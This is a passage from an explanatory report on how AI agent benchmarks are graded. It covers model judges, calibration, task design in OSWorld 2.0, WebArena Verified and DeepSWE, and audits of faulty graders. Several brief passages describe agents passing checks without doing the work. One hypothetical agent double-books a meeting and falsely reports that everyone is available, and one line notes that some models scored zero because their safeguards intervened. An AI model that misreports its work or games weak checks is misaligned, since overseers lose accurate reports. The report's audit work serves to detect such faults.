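The numerical errors would be easier to avoid. A benchmark could have the model find the relevant number in the agent's answer and have a script check whether it is within the 5% limit, since a script applies the limit the same way every time. However, the test answers were artificial, and real answers may rarely fall so close to the limit.

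### Where a judge is worth its errors

In the meeting task from earlier, a script and a model judge make different mistakes. A script that compares the booking with the calendars rejects the valid Wednesday hour that a cancellation email had freed. A model judge that reads the email can accept that hour, even if the benchmark's author never thought of it. But if an agent books an hour when someone is busy and writes that everyone is available, the judge may accept that statement without looking at the calendars, while the script would catch the clash.

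A judge is therefore most useful when good answers vary too widely for a script to describe, as with the rail pass recommendation, and less useful when software already records the result in a definite place. Many tasks have both kinds of requirement and can use both a script and a judge. For the travel report, a script could check the recipient and the totals, and a judge could decide whether the recommendation follows from the figures.

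Like model judges, human reviewers disagree with each other and miss details. They are too slow to grade every attempt on a large benchmark, but the METR studies show that a few reviews can reveal a lot about what a score leaves out.

### Narrow questions

A common way to make judges more consistent is to replace a broad question with several narrow yes-or-no questions. "Does the report give the price of the annual pass?" and "Does it recommend the option that its own figures show to be cheapest?" depend much less on taste than "Is this a good report?" If the verdict is wrong, the benchmark's author can also see which answer caused the error and rewrite that question.

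Narrow questions alone don't make a judge reliable. The MCP-Atlas judge already works claim by claim. In the phone study, a method that split each task into smaller goals was 78% to 84% accurate, depending on the model, compared with 85% to 91% for the simple method. A model wrote those goals, and a careful author might have written better ones.

A longer list also gives the judge more chances to reject good work if every answer must be yes. It has the same limitation as scripts, because the report that blames a salesman by name could satisfy every question the list's author thought to include. Ending with one broad question, such as whether the finance director could use the report as it stands, would catch some of what the list misses, but the answers would be less consistent.

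### Calibration on human labels

Calibration means measuring a judge's errors on attempts that people have already labelled. The benchmark's authors draw a random sample that includes both passes and failures, and human reviewers label it without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts gives estimates of α and β, which the authors can publish and use in the correction formula from the previous section. They should check each agent separately because a judge may grade one agent's style of work more leniently than another's, as Fiedler's biology example showed.

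The labels also let authors choose which errors to reduce. With GPT-5-mini as the model, Wang and colleagues combined the votes of their six methods. Raising the number of votes needed for a pass from three to five increased the share of passes that were deserved from 90.0% to 95.1%, but cut the share of successes the judges recognised from 93.3% to 67.4%. The five-vote rule would suit uses such as payments, where false acceptances do more harm.

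Calibration on one benchmark may not carry over to another. A judge trained on web tasks did worse in the phone study than all 30 main judges. Authors also have to repeat the calibration whenever the judge's model changes, as the 13.5-point difference in Operator's score shows. They can limit this work by fixing the model version and keeping the complete record of every attempt, so a new judge can grade the old attempts too.

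The reliability of human labels limits what calibrating a judge against them can show. On web and phone tasks, people agree with each other almost 90% of the time, so a judge that agrees with them only 70% of the time clearly has a problem. On tasks like GDPval's, a similar agreement rate may reflect only disagreement among the experts, and more labels from the same experts would not settle which verdicts are right.

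## How can tasks and environments be designed so that grading breaks less?

A benchmark author can prevent many wrong grades by changing what the agent works on and what the instruction asks for, before choosing whether a script or a judge will do the grading. Most of these changes also remove something that makes the real job hard, so the author has to decide which difficulties the benchmark can leave out.

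### Fixed websites, dates and data

Five of the seven broken tasks that Dong and colleagues found came from a benchmark that sends agents to the live web. Researchers can avoid such failures by hosting their own copies of websites, as WebArena does. The grader can then read the site's database directly instead of picking items out of a page. But the benchmark no longer tests whether an agent can cope with the obstacles and surprises of real sites.

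A copy can still depend on files kept elsewhere. *Web$hell* (2026), a study of how agents access the web, could run only 789 of the 812 tasks in *WebArena Verified*, a repaired version of WebArena described below. The other 23 need Wikipedia data that would no longer download.

The task author can also set the computer's clock to a fixed day and prepare data to match, so that "next Friday" always means the same date. This rules out tasks about current events. If the agent can visit real websites, the browser may also refuse to connect to a site whose security certificate was issued after the date on the clock.

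Agents may also get used to one frozen copy of a website, and their scores will then overstate how well they handle unfamiliar sites. *WebPageBench* (2026) reduces this problem by changing a site's interface while keeping each task's specification the same. Its graders check events that the site records, such as a submitted order, so moving a button doesn't affect grading. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests agents on versions of websites modelled on different eras. Both benchmarks restore some of the web's variety, but only the variations their designers chose to include.

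### Outcomes, accepted answers and tolerances

Grading only the outcome avoids rejecting valid methods the task author didn't foresee, but it also misses violations of rules about the method. Suppose an agent must get a manager's approval before paying each refund. If it pays first and gets the approval afterwards, the final records contain both and look correct. If the order matters, the author can have the software log both times and check only that the approval came before the payment.

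When several results are acceptable, the author can list them or write a rule that recognises them. A list works for a question with two correct names, but a rule works better for the meeting task. A program must be able to calculate whether a result satisfies the rule, so authors who rely on rules will tend to choose tasks about prices and calendars over tasks about advice.

Tolerances prevent false rejections over differences that don't matter. *ScopeAct* (2026) corrected five groups of tasks in AndroidWorld, the phone benchmark. One asks the agent to set the screen to full brightness. The grading script required an internal value of 255, but the phone displays 100% for anything from 249 to 255. In another, the requested name for a recording already ended in ".m4a", but the script added a second ".m4a" before looking for the file. The corrections changed between 0 and 12 of each agent's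 348 results, raising scores by 0 to 3.4 percentage points.

The brightness range is a good tolerance because it follows from what the user can see. Two faults in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long tasks that use web services, also had clear remedies. One check required the agent to give an amount in US dollars, although nothing available to the agent mentioned the currency. The corrected check compares only the numbers. Another check accepted only code 200 when the agent created a record, but the service correctly replied with 201, which also means success.

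*TimeWarp* ignores differences in capitals, accents, spacing and quotation marks when it compares text answers. It can treat "thirteen" as 13, and it matches whole words, so it doesn't find "10" inside "100". Numbers must match exactly unless the task sets a tolerance. These rules suit factual questions, but a grader that ignores capitals couldn't check whether the capitals in a report had been corrected.

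### Instructions that cover every check

A grader can wrongly reject a solution for missing a requirement that the instruction never stated. To prevent this, a task author can compare each check with the instruction, then either add the missing requirement to the instruction or drop the check. This fault persists in recent benchmarks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) audited 34 tasks from a collection that draws on 29 benchmarks, including GSO, and found that GSO instructions omitted a condition that the grader required.

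Adding requirements also takes decisions away from the agent, as SWE-Bench Pro's detailed instructions do.

The task author can give less away by putting the requirement in a document in the environment, such as a company's expense policy. The grader can then fairly enforce it, but the agent still has to find and apply it, as a new employee would. This takes more care, because the policy must be easy enough to find and must not contradict other documents.

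### Partial credit and removed tasks

Partial credit limits the damage from one faulty check, but the score no longer shows how often an agent finishes a task. Partial credit can also reward an agent for doing nothing. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of 240 office tasks, tested its graders on files that no agent had worked on. Seven document tasks gave 10% or 25% of the credit for unchanged files, and 15 spreadsheet tasks gave between 5% and 20% for empty ones. Benchmark designers can find checks that pass without any work by grading the starting files before release, and can then award points only for what the agent has to change.

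Some tasks have so many acceptable results that neither a rule nor a narrow question for a judge can cover them. Removing these tasks prevents many doubtful verdicts, but it probably reduces realism more than any other design choice because it can remove a whole kind of work. Suppose 30 of 100 office tasks involve giving advice, and the author drops all 30. An agent that scores 90% on the other 70 may be good at office work in general or only at work with checkable results. Readers could judge this better if authors published how many tasks they removed and what kinds of work they involved.

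### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab's OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, combines nearly all of these choices. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original OSWorld. The main example in its paper is an expense claim. The agent has to follow the employer's guidelines, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, and take the employee's details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency in the evidence and ask the user about it.

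The benchmark has 31 self-hosted websites, including copies of email, banking and travel services. Most have invented names, such as MailHub for Gmail, partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't open the real Gmail by mistake. Before each run, a script loads the site's starting data. Afterwards, the grader reads the final data and any files the agent uploaded. The task writers keep names, dates and amounts consistent across sites and documents, except where a contradiction is part of the task.

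Two features bring back some of the uncertainty that a fixed environment removes. In ten tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working. In one, the agent is filling in a purchase order under a manager's budget rules when a message makes an exception for one item. A later message raises the hardware budget and changes the approved supplier. An agent that doesn't check its messages will submit the wrong order.

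The other feature is a simulated user, a language model that answers the agent's questions from a set of facts prepared for the task. In a visa application, for example, the bank certificate shows $12,000 but the programme costs $18,000, so the agent should ask for a new certificate before submitting the form. XLANG Lab had people review the simulated user's replies at 20 points in each of 20 tasks. They judged every reply from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model the lab chose, to be reasonable. A real colleague, though, might misremember the amount or take two days to answer. Only six of the 108 tasks are labelled as requiring the agent to ask the user, so these situations have little effect on the total score.

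The grader checks the final state against all of a task's checkpoints (27.25 on average), in any order, so agents can use different methods. According to Snorkel AI's report of a talk by Mengqi Yuan, who co-led the project, important and difficult checkpoints carry more points. For example, entering a name might earn far fewer points than the fact on which the whole task depends. An agent that makes an early mistake can still earn points for later work, so Epoch AI charts the stricter score, which counts only tasks where every checkpoint passes.

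Model judges decide 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of the score for any task. They answer yes-or-no questions that scripts can't, such as whether an email suits its context. XLANG Lab tested each question on correct results and on wrong ones that a judge might mistake for correct. In a check covering 20 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people on 98.5% of the judged checkpoints, or 98.6% when weighted by points. Even if every disagreement moved the score in the same direction, the average partial score would change by less than 0.2 points (1.4% of 11.53). The strict score is more vulnerable because one wrong judgment can fail a whole task.

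### OSWorld 2.0's checks before and after release

XLANG Lab looked for both false acceptances and false rejections before release. A coding agent first wrote tests based on the scoring rules and the expected solutions. Two people, working independently, then completed each task from start to finish and checked that the instruction was clear and the points were sensibly divided. Finally, several leading agents attempted the task, and reviewers searched their attempts for solutions the task's author had missed.

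To find false acceptances, reviewers looked for results that would earn points without doing what the user asked. For example, if the user wants the shortest walking route, a script that checks only the stops would also accept a driving route. To find false rejections, they looked for correct results that lost points over harmless differences in format. If the acceptable results were limited, they loosened the script or used a narrow judge question. Otherwise, they made the instruction more specific or removed the task.

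Agents rarely succeeded on the longest tasks, so their attempts couldn't reveal many cases where a grader rejected correct work. No model whose results XLANG Lab broke down by task length completed a task that takes people more than 163 minutes. The evidence that graders accept correct work on those tasks therefore comes mainly from the two people who completed each one, and they may have used similar methods. Newer agents complete far more of the benchmark, so they are more likely to produce valid solutions that nobody anticipated.

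XLANG Lab corrects errors by publishing a new release and leaving the old one unchanged. Each release locks the versions of the tasks, websites, code and virtual machines, and the lab advises comparing scores only if they come from the same release. The second release, dated 8 August, followed about six weeks after the first. A new release doesn't show how many graders were wrong, since it may also contain other changes.

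Some scores published since the release are hard to compare. Steel, which collects published benchmark results, notes that Google tested Gemini 4 Argon on an offline subset of the August version, so its score isn't directly comparable with results from the full set. The subset probably exists because the benchmark still lets agents search the open web. Steel also lists a run in which Claude Opus 5 fully completed 31.43% of tasks, 13 points below its result on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. Different versions or settings might explain the gap. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 scored zero on some tasks because their safeguards intervened, so those zeros don't show whether the models could do the work.

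The design also affects which jobs the benchmark includes. XLANG Lab acknowledges that some occupations are under-represented because their work is harder to recreate, host and grade reliably.

### WebArena Verified

WebArena already had private websites and fixed data, so most of its grading errors had other causes. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a harder benchmark built on the same sites, describes the original checks. For a text answer, the grader checked for an exact match, searched for the expected words anywhere in the reply, or used a model to judge whether the meaning was the same. For other tasks, it checked the final web address or particular elements of a page.

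*WebArena Verified* kept WebArena's websites and reviewed all 812 tasks, correcting reference answers and graders and rewriting ambiguous instructions. The agent now reports its result in separate fields for the kind of operation, its status and any data it has found, so a correct answer can no longer fail because of a few friendly words around it. If the task is impossible, the agent chooses a status that marks it as impossible.

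The grader then compares each piece of data according to its type. If the answer is a price, it can treat "$1,200.00" and "1200" as the same number. A search for the characters "1200" would miss "$1,200.00" and wrongly accept "11200". ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, part of the project's documentation, explains that this exact matching by type replaced both the word searches and the model judge.

For tasks that change something on a website, the new grader examines network events, the messages that the browser sends to the site's server. Suppose an agent has to change the delivery address on an order. When it saves the form, the browser sends a request containing the order number and the new address. A script that looks for the address on the page may fail if someone rearranges the page, but the request can stay the same. Researchers can also save the network record and grade it again later without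 running the websites.

The changes reduced false rejections by about 11% for the one agent that the project's abstract mentions. The wording could mean a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. If the old graders rejected 20% of successful attempts, the new rate would be about 18% if the fall is relative and about 9% if it is in percentage points. The figure doesn't cover false acceptances.

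Checking network events makes grading less sensitive to changes in the website, but it also brings back a restriction on how the agent does the task. An agent can often change an order through a site's API, an interface that lets programs use the site without a browser. The order ends up correct, but the browser never sends the request that the grader checks for. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) had this problem when comparing agents that use browsers with agents that use APIs. It kept the revised instructions but, where it could, went back to WebArena's older checks of answers and page contents.

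### DeepSWE's new tests

The audits of SWE-bench showed how poorly tests written for one fix can suit other fixes. Datacurve's benchmark DeepSWE avoids reusing existing tests by using 113 new tasks across 91 active open-source projects. In *DeepSWE*, a talk on how Datacurve built the benchmark, Shi (2026) explains that the task writers are often maintainers or major contributors who know what a good change to their project looks like.

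According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE* documentation, each task comes with hidden tests of what the finished program does. The grader accepts any solution that behaves correctly, whatever its internal names and structure. The reference solution is only for reviewers to check the task and is not used in grading.

Shi illustrates the principle with a function called runHook, which must run code supplied by the user. One test supplies code that finishes immediately. The other supplies code that waits a hundredth of a second, and checks that runHook doesn't finish before that code does. These tests let an agent write any number of helper functions and name them freely, whereas the pylint test discussed earlier requires one particular function name.

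These tests still have to call the code they check. Shi's example loads runHook from a particular file, so the agent has to learn both names from the instruction or the existing code. DeepSWE's instructions average 2,158 characters, about half the length of SWE-Bench Pro's, while its reference solutions average 668 lines. Shi acknowledges that the instructions sometimes still hint at a method and suggests that adding model judges might allow the instructions to be less specific.

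New tasks are less authentic than real bug reports. An expert writes a clear request for the benchmark, so the agent doesn't have to make sense of a frustrated user's message. Shi also notes that finding bugs and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) are under-represented, and attributes this to the focus on long tasks. Refactoring would also be hard to grade with behavioural tests, because the program should behave the same before and after. Tests written from scratch can still be incomplete. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found stated requirements that DeepSWE's tests didn't check.

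Benchmark designers can also keep real requests and replace only the tests. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) takes tasks from records of developers working with coding agents, then creates new tests for them. It improves the tests by running them on deliberately faulty versions of the code, which they should reject, and on work by a "blind" solver. If the solver sees only the task, as the name suggests, its correct solutions can expose tests that are too strict.

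### A hotel search, redesigned

Suppose a benchmark contains the task "Find the cheapest New York hotel for two next weekend." A person could act usefully on this request, but writing a fair grader for it is almost impossible. On a Tuesday, "next weekend" could mean the coming one or the one after. "New York" might include Jersey City, a short train ride from Manhattan. The advertised price may leave out taxes and compulsory fees, and it may change before the grader checks it. The request also doesn't specify whether the agent should name the hotel, leave its page open or book a room.

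The author first builds a fixed booking site, similar to OSWorld 2.0's TravelHub, with invented hotels, room sizes, prices and vacancies. The computer's clock always starts on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The agent has no access to other websites, and the new instruction reads:

"On the booking site, find the New York City hotel with the lowest total price for two adults sharing one room from Friday 19 June to Sunday 21 June 2026. Count only hotels in the five boroughs. Include taxes and compulsory fees, and ignore member discounts. If hotels tie, choose any of them. Save your choice to the trip 'New York June', but don't book it."

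With a tax rate of 15%, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the total price is

total = 1.15 × (Friday rate + Saturday rate + 2 × nightly fee)

The site's data includes several hotels that look cheaper than they are or don't meet the conditions. All hotels not in this table cost more than $391.

| Hotel | Borough or city | Friday and Saturday rates | Nightly fee | Total | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
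| Pier Nine | Jersey City | $120, $120 | $0 | $276.00 | No, outside New York City |
| Alder Inn | Bronx | $130, $130 | $0 | $299.00 | No, only single rooms left |
| Harbor Court | Manhattan | $150, $150 | $35 | $425.50 | No, dearer after fees |
| Mercer Yard | Brooklyn | $155, $155 | $15 | $391.00 | Yes |
| Linden House | Queens | $165, $175 | $0 | $391.00 | Yes |

The grader calculates the set of accepted answers from the site's data. It works in whole cents because rounding errors could otherwise break the tie. The task author should also work out the answer by hand from the pages the agent will see. If the database contains a fee that the site never displays, the grader's answer will be wrong from the user's point of view, even if its arithmetic is correct.

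After the agent stops, the final-state check reads the database and passes the attempt if all of these conditions hold:

1. The trip "New York June" contains at least one hotel, and every hotel in it belongs to the accepted set.
2. The saved stay runs from 19 to 21 June, for two adults in one room.
3. The agent hasn't booked anything or changed the user's other trips.

The check ignores search history, the time of saving and the order in which the agent viewed hotels. Saving both tied hotels passes, since few users would mind. Before release, the author can create end states with known verdicts and run the grader on them. The grader should accept Mercer Yard and Linden House, but reject Harbor Court, either accepted hotel saved for 12 to 14 June, and a correct hotel that the agent also booked.

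This version should produce few wrong verdicts and give the same results next year. Compared with the original request, it no longer measures whether an agent can:

- work out which weekend the user means, or realise that it should ask
- decide which costs matter to the user, since the instruction defines the price
- choose which websites to search and compare their offers, including the hotels' own sites
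- deal with CAPTCHAs, unfamiliar page designs, or prices that change during the search
- recognise a misleading listing or an unreliable review
- point out that a much better hotel costs only $10 more
- explain its choice clearly, because the grader doesn't read the final message

The author can restore some of these. The site could reveal the nightly fee only on the last page before payment, as some real sites do. A simulated user could answer a question about the dates, and a message could arrive halfway through saying that a third person is coming. Each addition needs its own facts, accepted results and trial end states. Searching the real web is different, because the correct answer changes from hour to hour. Researchers could test this by running the original request a few times on live sites and having people check each result against the prices at that moment.

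## How are graders tested and repaired, and what does the work cost?

Before any agent tries a task, the task's author can test the grader by running it on attempts whose correct verdicts are already known, as in the hotel search.

### Attempts of known quality

Zhang and colleagues, who tested the MCP-Atlas judge, set out a systematic version of this method in *Veritas* (November 2026). A sound grader should meet five conditions:

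1. The reference solution passes.
2. An attempt that does nothing fails.
3. A near-miss, which falls just short of a correct solution, fails.
4. An equivalent solution, which is correct but differs from the reference, passes.
5. Repeated runs give the same verdicts.

Suppose an agent handling customer support for an online shop receives the instruction "Refund the broken mug on order 512 to the customer's gift card." The mug cost £12, and the order also contains a £30 teapot. The author's first grading script passes an attempt if the order shows a £12 refund with the reason "damaged".

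| Test attempt | Correct verdict | First script | Corrected script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution: £12 to the gift card, reason "damaged" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No action | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Near-miss: £30 to the gift card | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Near-miss: £12 to the customer's bank card | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Equivalent: £12 to the gift card, reason "broken on arrival" | Pass | Fail | Pass |

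The first script doesn't check where the money went, so it can pass a wrong result. It also requires a reason that the instruction doesn't specify, so it can fail a correct one. The corrected script checks the gift card but doesn't check the reason.

The author then runs the corrected script three times on each attempt. If the shop takes a few seconds to process a refund, the script may read the order too early, so the reference solution might pass twice and fail once. Making the script wait for the refund to finish would fix this.

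The author can also check the test attempts by temporarily deleting a condition from the grader. Without the gift-card condition, for example, the refund to the bank card should pass. If deleting a condition changes no verdict, none of the attempts tests that condition, and the author needs another near-miss.

Zhang and colleagues produced many near-misses automatically by removing one step from a reference solution or slightly changing one value. Where the reference solution was a script, they cut it short or damaged one of its output files. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered results. A manual check found that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, in some cases because the change had removed only a printed message. The other 10 exposed real faults in six tasks.

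Even the first condition can be hard to check. Of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks that Zhang and colleagues tried, 22 had a reference solution that failed the benchmark's own tests on their computers. Ten more gave no verdict, and one environment didn't build. They attributed these problems to their own set-up and left the tasks out.

A grader can do well on such attempts and still be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues ran the tests for 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks on the reference solution, on an empty change and, where possible, on the reference solution with one line missing. For 138 tasks, every verdict was right in all three runs. But removing a line is a crude way to make a nearly correct fix. The check also included no alternative correct fixes, so it could not reveal the overly strict tests that other audits found in the same benchmark.

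### Official graders that accept too much

The *Veritas* audit covered the official graders of six benchmarks. The table shows all but MCP-Atlas. For the two Terminal-Bench collections, it counts only tasks that ran properly.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed fault | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline and banking) | 146 | 57 | Accepts a near-miss or an attempt that does nothing |
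| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 | Gives full marks with part of the fix removed |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 | Accepts wrong work or, less often, rejects correct work |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 | Accepts a faulty result |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 | Accepts a faulty result |

In 24 of the τ²-bench tasks, all about airlines, the correct response is to leave the records alone, for instance because the airline's rules forbid what the customer wants. In 23 of these tasks, the grader checks only that the records are unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. In another 33 tasks, the grader rejects an attempt that does nothing but accepts at least one near-miss. On average, it catches only 53% of a task's near-misses.

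No τ²-bench grader rejected an equivalent solution, but the equivalents were just the reference solution plus something harmless, such as an extra look at a record. They couldn't show whether a grader would reject a correct solution of a different kind, like the loophole Claude Opus 4.5 found in the airline's policy. On this benchmark, the audit was therefore much better at finding false acceptances than false rejections.

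Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSWE's tests were the strongest they examined. They removed one block of changed lines at a time from each reference solution, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one of these incomplete versions still earned full marks. Removing a single line gave the same result on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 the line was only a comment or documentation, so they didn't use 50 as their main figure. A whole block might also be dispensable, and the gaps found on some of the 36 tasks may matter little in practice.

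Agents' Last Exam, whose tasks follow professional workflows, has a separate grading program for each task. The 82 programs in the audit run to about 43,000 lines of code. A model read them and reported 723 suspected faults. A second model tried to refute each report, counting any doubt as a refutation, and 158 survived. Zhang and colleagues then tested 70 of these by building attempts at the tasks. They confirmed 36 faults, in 27 tasks, and refuted two. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't earn full marks on their computers. If all 158 surviving reports were right, 62 of the 82 tasks would be faulty.

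Of the 158 reports, 91 described a grader that was too lenient and 29 described one that was too strict. One grader checks five totals for a set of transactions but not which customer each transaction belongs to, so it would give full marks to an agent that listed them all under "unknown customer". Another gives zero to standard commands for SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on shared computers.

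### Graders written by machines reject too much

Because expert-written graders are expensive, the main aim of *Veritas* was to have agents write them. The agent sees the instruction and the starting environment, but no reference solution or attempts. Zhang and colleagues compared ten set-ups, all using GLM-5.2. On Terminal-Bench, the resulting graders accepted only 30% to 52% of the reference solutions.

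A missing verdict counts as a rejection in these figures, which explains some of the low results. But the graders from the paper's own system nearly always gave a verdict, and they still accepted only 45%. They were much better at recognising bad work. On 97% of tasks they rejected an attempt that did nothing, and they rejected 89% of the incomplete or damaged results that fail the official tests.

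In one airline task, for example, a customer with silver status books a basic economy ticket and asks for the full free baggage allowance, which is one bag. The agent that wrote the grader had not seen the airline's policy and assumed that basic economy includes no free bags, so its grader rejected a correct booking with one free bag.

People and machines probably err in opposite directions because they start from different information. A benchmark author has a working solution and checks the parts that seem important, so the grader misses faults elsewhere. An agent without a solution has to guess what a correct result looks like, and each wrong guess can make the grader reject good work.

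Giving the agent more information can make its graders worse. The system includes nine short rules, such as making each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. When the agent had its extra background material without these rules, its graders' agreement with the official τ²-bench verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.25 on a version of Cohen's kappa. The same agent's graders had scored 0.56 when the agent had no help. With the background material but not the rules, the agent wrote more checks, and its graders rejected more correct work.

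### What real attempts reveal

When a grader's author also writes the attempts used to test it, those attempts may reflect the author's own misunderstandings. Agents' attempts can expose these misunderstandings if somebody investigates the failures. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, recorded 28 grader defects while building and checking ReviveBench. In this benchmark, agents either revive software that no longer runs or build engineering programs, such as a circuit simulator, from written specifications. Twenty-four of the defects made graders reject correct work, and two made them accept wrong work. Liu and colleagues had first blamed the model for all but one of the 28.

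If the reference answers and the grader's formulas rest on the same wrong assumption, they will match perfectly, and the error is easy to miss because the reference solution passes. Liu and colleagues found several ways to avoid this circularity.

They solved every numerical case with the method the instruction told agents to use, and measured how accurate the results were. Four of the grader's tolerances were tighter than that method could achieve, so an agent could have followed the instruction exactly and still failed.

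They also looked for failed attempts that agreed. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures, and the grader rejected all three because the reference solution applied a scale factor that the specification never defined. Agreement is only a reason to investigate, though. In another case, four attempts agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The benchmark had measured the area of a self-crossing shape in two different ways.

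Working out expected answers by hand can catch errors in a reference program. In one task, the reference program applied a delay that contradicted the specification's worked example. The same program had produced the expected answers, so comparing its output with them did not reveal the error. Liu and colleagues noticed the error only when three models produced identical records that ran one step ahead of the reference.

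One of the false acceptances happened because the grading rule allowed a small margin of error, which is reasonable for a measurement but not for a proof of error. An attempt could earn full marks if at least 90% of its circuit designs were correct, so one with 12 of 13 correct (92%) passed even though a formal check had proved the other circuit wrong.

### Audits that compare the instruction with the tests

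Investigating every failure by hand takes too long when a collection has hundreds or thousands of tasks. In the cheapest automated audit, models read each task's instruction and tests without running anything. Aggarwal and Hu used this method in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, described earlier, where two models together caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

The two models flagged 97% of the overspecified tasks that OpenAI had left out of SWE-bench Verified, but only 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro, whose longer instructions leave subtler gaps. GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the fair tasks, and requiring Claude Opus 5.5 to agree reduced this to 4%. When Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on 138 tasks, six flags changed.

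All these judgements cost $94 in model fees, or about seven cents a task. The price is low partly because the models don't explore the project's code. They may therefore flag a detail that a convention elsewhere in the project already settles, or miss a requirement that appears only in the code.

### Audits that demand a counterexample

An automated audit can produce stronger evidence by running code. If a test seems too strict, a model can write a different fix that follows the instruction and check whether the test rejects it. If a test seems too lenient, the model can look for a case that an attempt that passed the test gets wrong.

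Yikai Zhang and a different team applied this method to SWE-Gym in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). SWE-Gym is a collection of programming tasks for training agents and, like SWE-bench, takes its tasks and tests from GitHub. The team had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rate every condition in the tests that fail before a fix and must pass after it. If either model suspected that a condition was too strict, each model wrote an alternative fix and ran the tests on it. The two models reviewed and debated most of the cases on which they disagreed. The team concluded that 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had tests that reject correct fixes.

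Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative fix, but not that the fix is a reasonable response to the instruction. To check that judgement, two authors independently examined 45 suspect conditions without seeing the audit's verdicts. In 33 cases, both agreed that the instruction and the code left the detail open. They also ran a fuller investigation of 79 randomly chosen tasks that the audit had cleared, and found two missed faults.

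Reading alone would have given nearly the same results. Claude's first ratings matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's matched it on 95%. The work beyond reading mainly provides concrete evidence that others can check and dispute. It cost at least $1.30 a task, not counting the GPT agent's runs.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues repaired tasks by adding the missing requirement to the instruction without revealing the solution. This was often impossible, and only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed their checks. They removed the other faulty tasks and released the remaining 1,087 as SWE-Gym-Verified. On the repaired tasks with comparable measurements, a small model succeeded about two more times in eight tries than before. In one task, one added sentence raised its successes from none to seven.

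The same work can also improve training. The team trained one copy of a small model on 512 audited tasks and another on 512 original tasks of similar difficulty. The copy trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro described below.

Yao and colleagues used TestJack to look for the opposite fault, where a grader passes an attempt that misses a requirement. A model lists the instruction's requirements, looks for one that a passing attempt may have missed, and writes a test for it. The reference solution must pass the new test, and the attempt must fail it. A second model then rejects any test that checks for something the instruction doesn't require.

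In one DeepSWE task, the agent had to let users of a small programming language replace parts of a list, including in reverse order. One attempt copied the new values into the list one at a time, which works when they come from another list. But if a user sets the list 1, 2, 3 to its own reverse, the code overwrites the 3 before copying it and produces 1, 2, 1. The official tests always used two separate lists, so the attempt passed.

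TestJack found such a test for 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts, or 34.4%. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. The attempts came from different sets of agents, and DeepSWE tasks require much larger changes, with more requirements to miss, so its higher share doesn't necessarily mean that its tests are worse. TestJack can't detect an attempt that repeats a mistake in the reference solution, because every new test has to pass on that solution.

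A cheaper version of the audit examines up to three attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It cost $4,037 for three benchmarks, 15.4% of the full audit's cost. It found 72.4% of the faulty attempts that the full audit had found, but only 49.2% of its rejections matched the full audit's. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague instructions. A test may fairly expose one attempt's mistake but reject other attempts over a detail the instruction left unclear.

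| Audit | What it looks for | Measured reliability | Approximate cost in model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spec-Test Coverage Gap | Tests that require unstated details | Catches 89% of clear cases, wrongly flags 4% of fair tasks | $0.07 a task |
| SWE-Gym-Verified | Tests that reject an alternative fix | Both human reviewers upheld 33 of 45 flags; 2 faults in 79 cleared tasks | At least $1.30 a task |
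| TestJack, full version | Passing attempts that break a requirement | The cheaper version found 72% of the same faulty attempts | $9 a passing attempt |

TestJack's cost is derived from the price of the cheaper version. It costs more because its tests have to fit the mistakes that particular agents make, which makes them harder to find. Tests written without reference to any attempts found only 9.9% of the faulty attempts on the same three benchmarks. Those tests were written using SWE-ABS, the method that strengthened SWE-bench Verified.

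### The OSWorld repair

The people who repair a benchmark have to decide which reported faults are real and what to change. This can take much longer than expected, as XLANG Lab found with OSWorld. The lab spent more than 400 hours on checks before the release and hundreds more on maintenance afterwards. It still needed about ten people for about two months to deal with the roughly 300 faults that users reported. If they worked full time, that is roughly 3,200 hours, up to about eight times as long as the checks before release.

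The lab tried to change a task's grader before changing its instructions, so that agents would face the same tasks and scores would stay as comparable as possible. When an instruction had several reasonable readings, the lab often changed the grader to accept more results. For example, the repaired grader for the task of joining two data files accepts every valid way of handling the second row of headings.

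Other repairs made the graders less sensitive to irrelevant details. Some now check a page's web address instead of its internal structure, which changes more often. Others accept a range of shades for a colour, or ignore a dollar sign that doesn't affect a spreadsheet's values. An e-book grader had multiplied its partial scores together, so a single zero made the total zero. The team switched to averaging them.

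Some faults lay outside the grader. The team made set-up steps wait until a program had opened, replaced a ticket website that blocked agents, and moved the benchmark's files away from Google Drive. It also marked tasks that were likely to break again.
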